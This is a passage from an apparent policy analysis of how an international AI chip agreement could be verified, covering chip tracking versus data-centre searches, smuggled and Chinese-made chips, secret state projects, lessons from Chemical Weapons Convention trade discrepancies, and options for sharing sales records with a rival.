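For small clusters, Scher and colleagues rate the sales data as more useful to foreign inspectors than to the government, which is surprising because the inspectors would see less of it. The reason may be that inspectors have fewer alternatives, since they can't run sting operations in another country. But the lower rating is easier to believe. Sixteen H100s fill just two servers, which a buyer could get from a small reseller or second-hand, and those sales have the worst records.

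### Tracking chips instead of searching for data centers

Sales records matter more if inspectors can't find data centers by other means. Scher and Thiergart give three reasons to concentrate on chips.

A government could hide a data center big enough to matter, because developers can increasingly train one model across several sites. A project that needs 100,000 H100s might use 20 sites with 5,000 each. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to stand out. Chips' computing power per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued, a site with the same computing power would need only about 1.5 megawatts after three years.

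The second reason to track chips is that the agreement is about them. Searching every data center would be intrusive, because some run classified government networks, and mostly pointless, because more than 80 percent of the electricity that data centers used in 2024 went to work other than AI. The third reason is that the supply chain is narrow. Fewer than 20 fabrication plants make the chips, so inspectors have a manageable place to start counting.

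Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, support the first argument. They consider satellites reliable only for data centers above about 10 megawatts. They also cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (78 percent) to the companies that own them, but located the data centers of only about 15 percent. (Koopmanschap and Barten call these chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's estimate in H100-equivalents.) The comparison somewhat overstates how well chip tracking works, because Epoch AI looked only for large data centers and worked out the owners mostly from financial estimates rather than shipment records.

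Of the remaining 4.5 million, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. They conclude that as smaller clusters became dangerous, finding hidden existing chips would be the first part of an agreement to fail. Tracking new chips should work for longer, although they assess only its technical feasibility, not whether governments would accept it.

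Chinese-made chips are the hardest test for Scher and Thiergart's argument. Wasil and colleagues list local manufacture as a way to evade customs checks, since a Huawei chip that stays in China never crosses a border. China's supply chain may be narrow too, but inspectors could use that only if the government let them into the foundries. Even then, they would largely have to trust China's account of past production. The lowest and highest outside estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by about 600,000 chips, enough for 120 clusters of 5,000 chips each.

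Smuggled chips are a smaller but still serious problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and the suppliers' records place those chips in other countries. Chinese officials would have a better chance of finding them than foreign inspectors would. Under the draft agreement, governments could pay owners to bring their chips into monitored data centers. But a truthful declaration might reveal who had smuggled the chips, so the United States might have to promise not to use declarations to prosecute anyone.

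Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that distributed training undermines size limits that exempt small clusters, such as the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and recommends chip tracking among other countermeasures. This strengthens the case for recording even the smallest sales.

Old chips also matter more in verifying an agreement than in export enforcement. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total, so old chips matter even though new ones soon outnumber them. Those chips can also become more dangerous as algorithms improve. The computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about a factor of three each year, so a job that once took 10,000 H100s would take about 1,100 two years later.

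### Could a secret state project avoid the records?

Scher and colleagues argue that even classified government programs probably bought their chips "through traceable channels at some point in the supply chain". This is plausible because few governments can get advanced AI chips made domestically. A military laboratory that wanted 20,000 H100s would have needed Nvidia, TSMC and a server builder, even if a front company placed the order.

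Supplier records could help expose a secret project even if they didn't list its laboratory. Suppose foreign suppliers delivered 1.5 million chips to a country, and its register lists 1.4 million. The government would have to explain the missing 100,000, which would include the project's chips wherever it was located.

Supplier records are unreliable for verification if a government controls every company that handled the chips. A Chinese program that used only Huawei chips might leave no records abroad except those for imported parts and equipment. An American program could get chips that Google had designed for its own data centers. There would be no invoice to a final customer, but the foundry would still know how many chips it had made.

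Checking supplier records also fails if the records don't lead to where the chips are now. If a project bought smuggled servers, the records would end at the last honest seller. Companies may also have discarded old invoices, or a government may have prepared for the agreement by falsely recording thousands of chips as scrapped. The draft's rule that officials must witness the destruction of chips would come too late to prevent those false records.

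Record-keeping errors could also hide a secret project. If clerks left 1 percent of the chips out of a registry of ten million, the 100,000 missing chips would match the size of the 20-site project that Scher and Thiergart describe. Purchase records are therefore more likely to reveal a very large secret program than one with a few thousand chips, unless inspectors have serial numbers and can ask about each missing chip.

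### How often chemical trade declarations disagree

Member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention already declare each year how much they have imported and exported of certain chemicals that have peaceful uses but can also help make weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compares the exporter's figure with the importer's.

States' declarations of chemical transfers under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) usually disagree. According to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), states declared 1,603 transfers for 2019, 817 of them above the reporting thresholds. The OPCW found discrepancies in 581 of those 817 (71 percent), involving 92 countries. The Stimson Center describes the rates in earlier years as similar.

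The OPCW counts a discrepancy only if one country declares a transfer above the threshold and the other declares nothing, or if their figures differ by more than the threshold. For the chemicals with the widest commercial use, the threshold is 30 tonnes. Guidance from the OPCW (2022) gives an invented example in which one country declares exports of 55 tonnes and the other declares imports of 20 tonnes. This counts as a discrepancy because the 35-tonne difference exceeds the threshold.

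Mismatches arise partly because countries count imports and exports differently. The World Trade Organization (WTO) describes decisions by the treaty's members to standardize their methods and reduce these mismatches. The exporting and importing countries can also declare a shipment in different years if it leaves in December and arrives in January, and a small importer may not know that it has to report.

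Because so many mismatches are innocent, a discrepancy is poor evidence of cheating. The OPCW's secretariat works with the countries to resolve discrepancies, but a secret diversion of chemicals could go unnoticed among hundreds of ordinary errors. Serial numbers would make errors in chip records easier to resolve, but not if governments exchanged only annual totals, which wouldn't show which shipment caused a difference.

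A tolerance like the 30-tonne threshold would also be risky. If inspectors ignored annual differences of up to 100 chips per trading partner, a country with 50 partners could hide 5,000 chips a year without triggering an inquiry.

### Sharing records with a rival

More detailed records would make cheating harder, but they would also reveal to a rival where a country's chips are and who uses them. Governments have accepted similar risks before. Under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange the coordinates and site diagrams of their declared strategic weapons, and they kept that agreement classified. Companies that want to protect their customer lists might object more strongly than militaries would.

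| Option | What the rival learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full records | Customers, locations and quantities | A leak would do the most damage |
| Random samples | Details of a small share of the sales | A government can leave sales off the list before anyone draws the sample |
| Totals or ranges | The approximate size of the stock | Inspectors can't match a total to particular chips |
| Trusted third party | Only whether the records match, if the third party keeps the rest secret | Both sides must trust its staff and its computer security |

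Checking only a sample of entries keeps most of the data private, but it works only if a government can't change the list afterwards. To prevent changes, the government could give the other side a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry on the first day. If a random number were mixed into each entry first, the fingerprints would reveal nothing about the sales. When inspectors later asked for an entry, they could check that it matched its original fingerprint. The government could still lie at the start, but it couldn't invent an explanation after learning which entries the inspectors had picked.

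Totals are the least intrusive option, and the Chemical Weapons Convention makes them even less intrusive by letting countries declare small amounts as "<30 tonnes". A similar range for chips could hide a military's exact purchases, but it would be of little use for finding 5,000 missing chips.

A third party could compare both countries' full records and report only the mismatches. The draft agreement's technical body looks suited to this, but the draft requires it to pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. Scher and colleagues want both countries to be able to draw their own conclusions, which is understandable when neither trusts the other. But sharing every sales record with the rival gives governments a strong reason to hand over as little as possible. A body that could keep company names and exact addresses secret would probably get better data.

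States could use different options for different records. For sales between countries, full exchange reveals relatively little, because the exporting country already has half of the information. Domestic sales are more sensitive, so random samples with fingerprints would suit them better. Inspectors could then compare both sets of records with the number of chips they had seen leave the foundries.

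Military and intelligence data centers would need separate rules. The draft allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. A government with something to hide would have an incentive to classify more of its data centers as military, so the agreement should limit how many chips those rules can cover.
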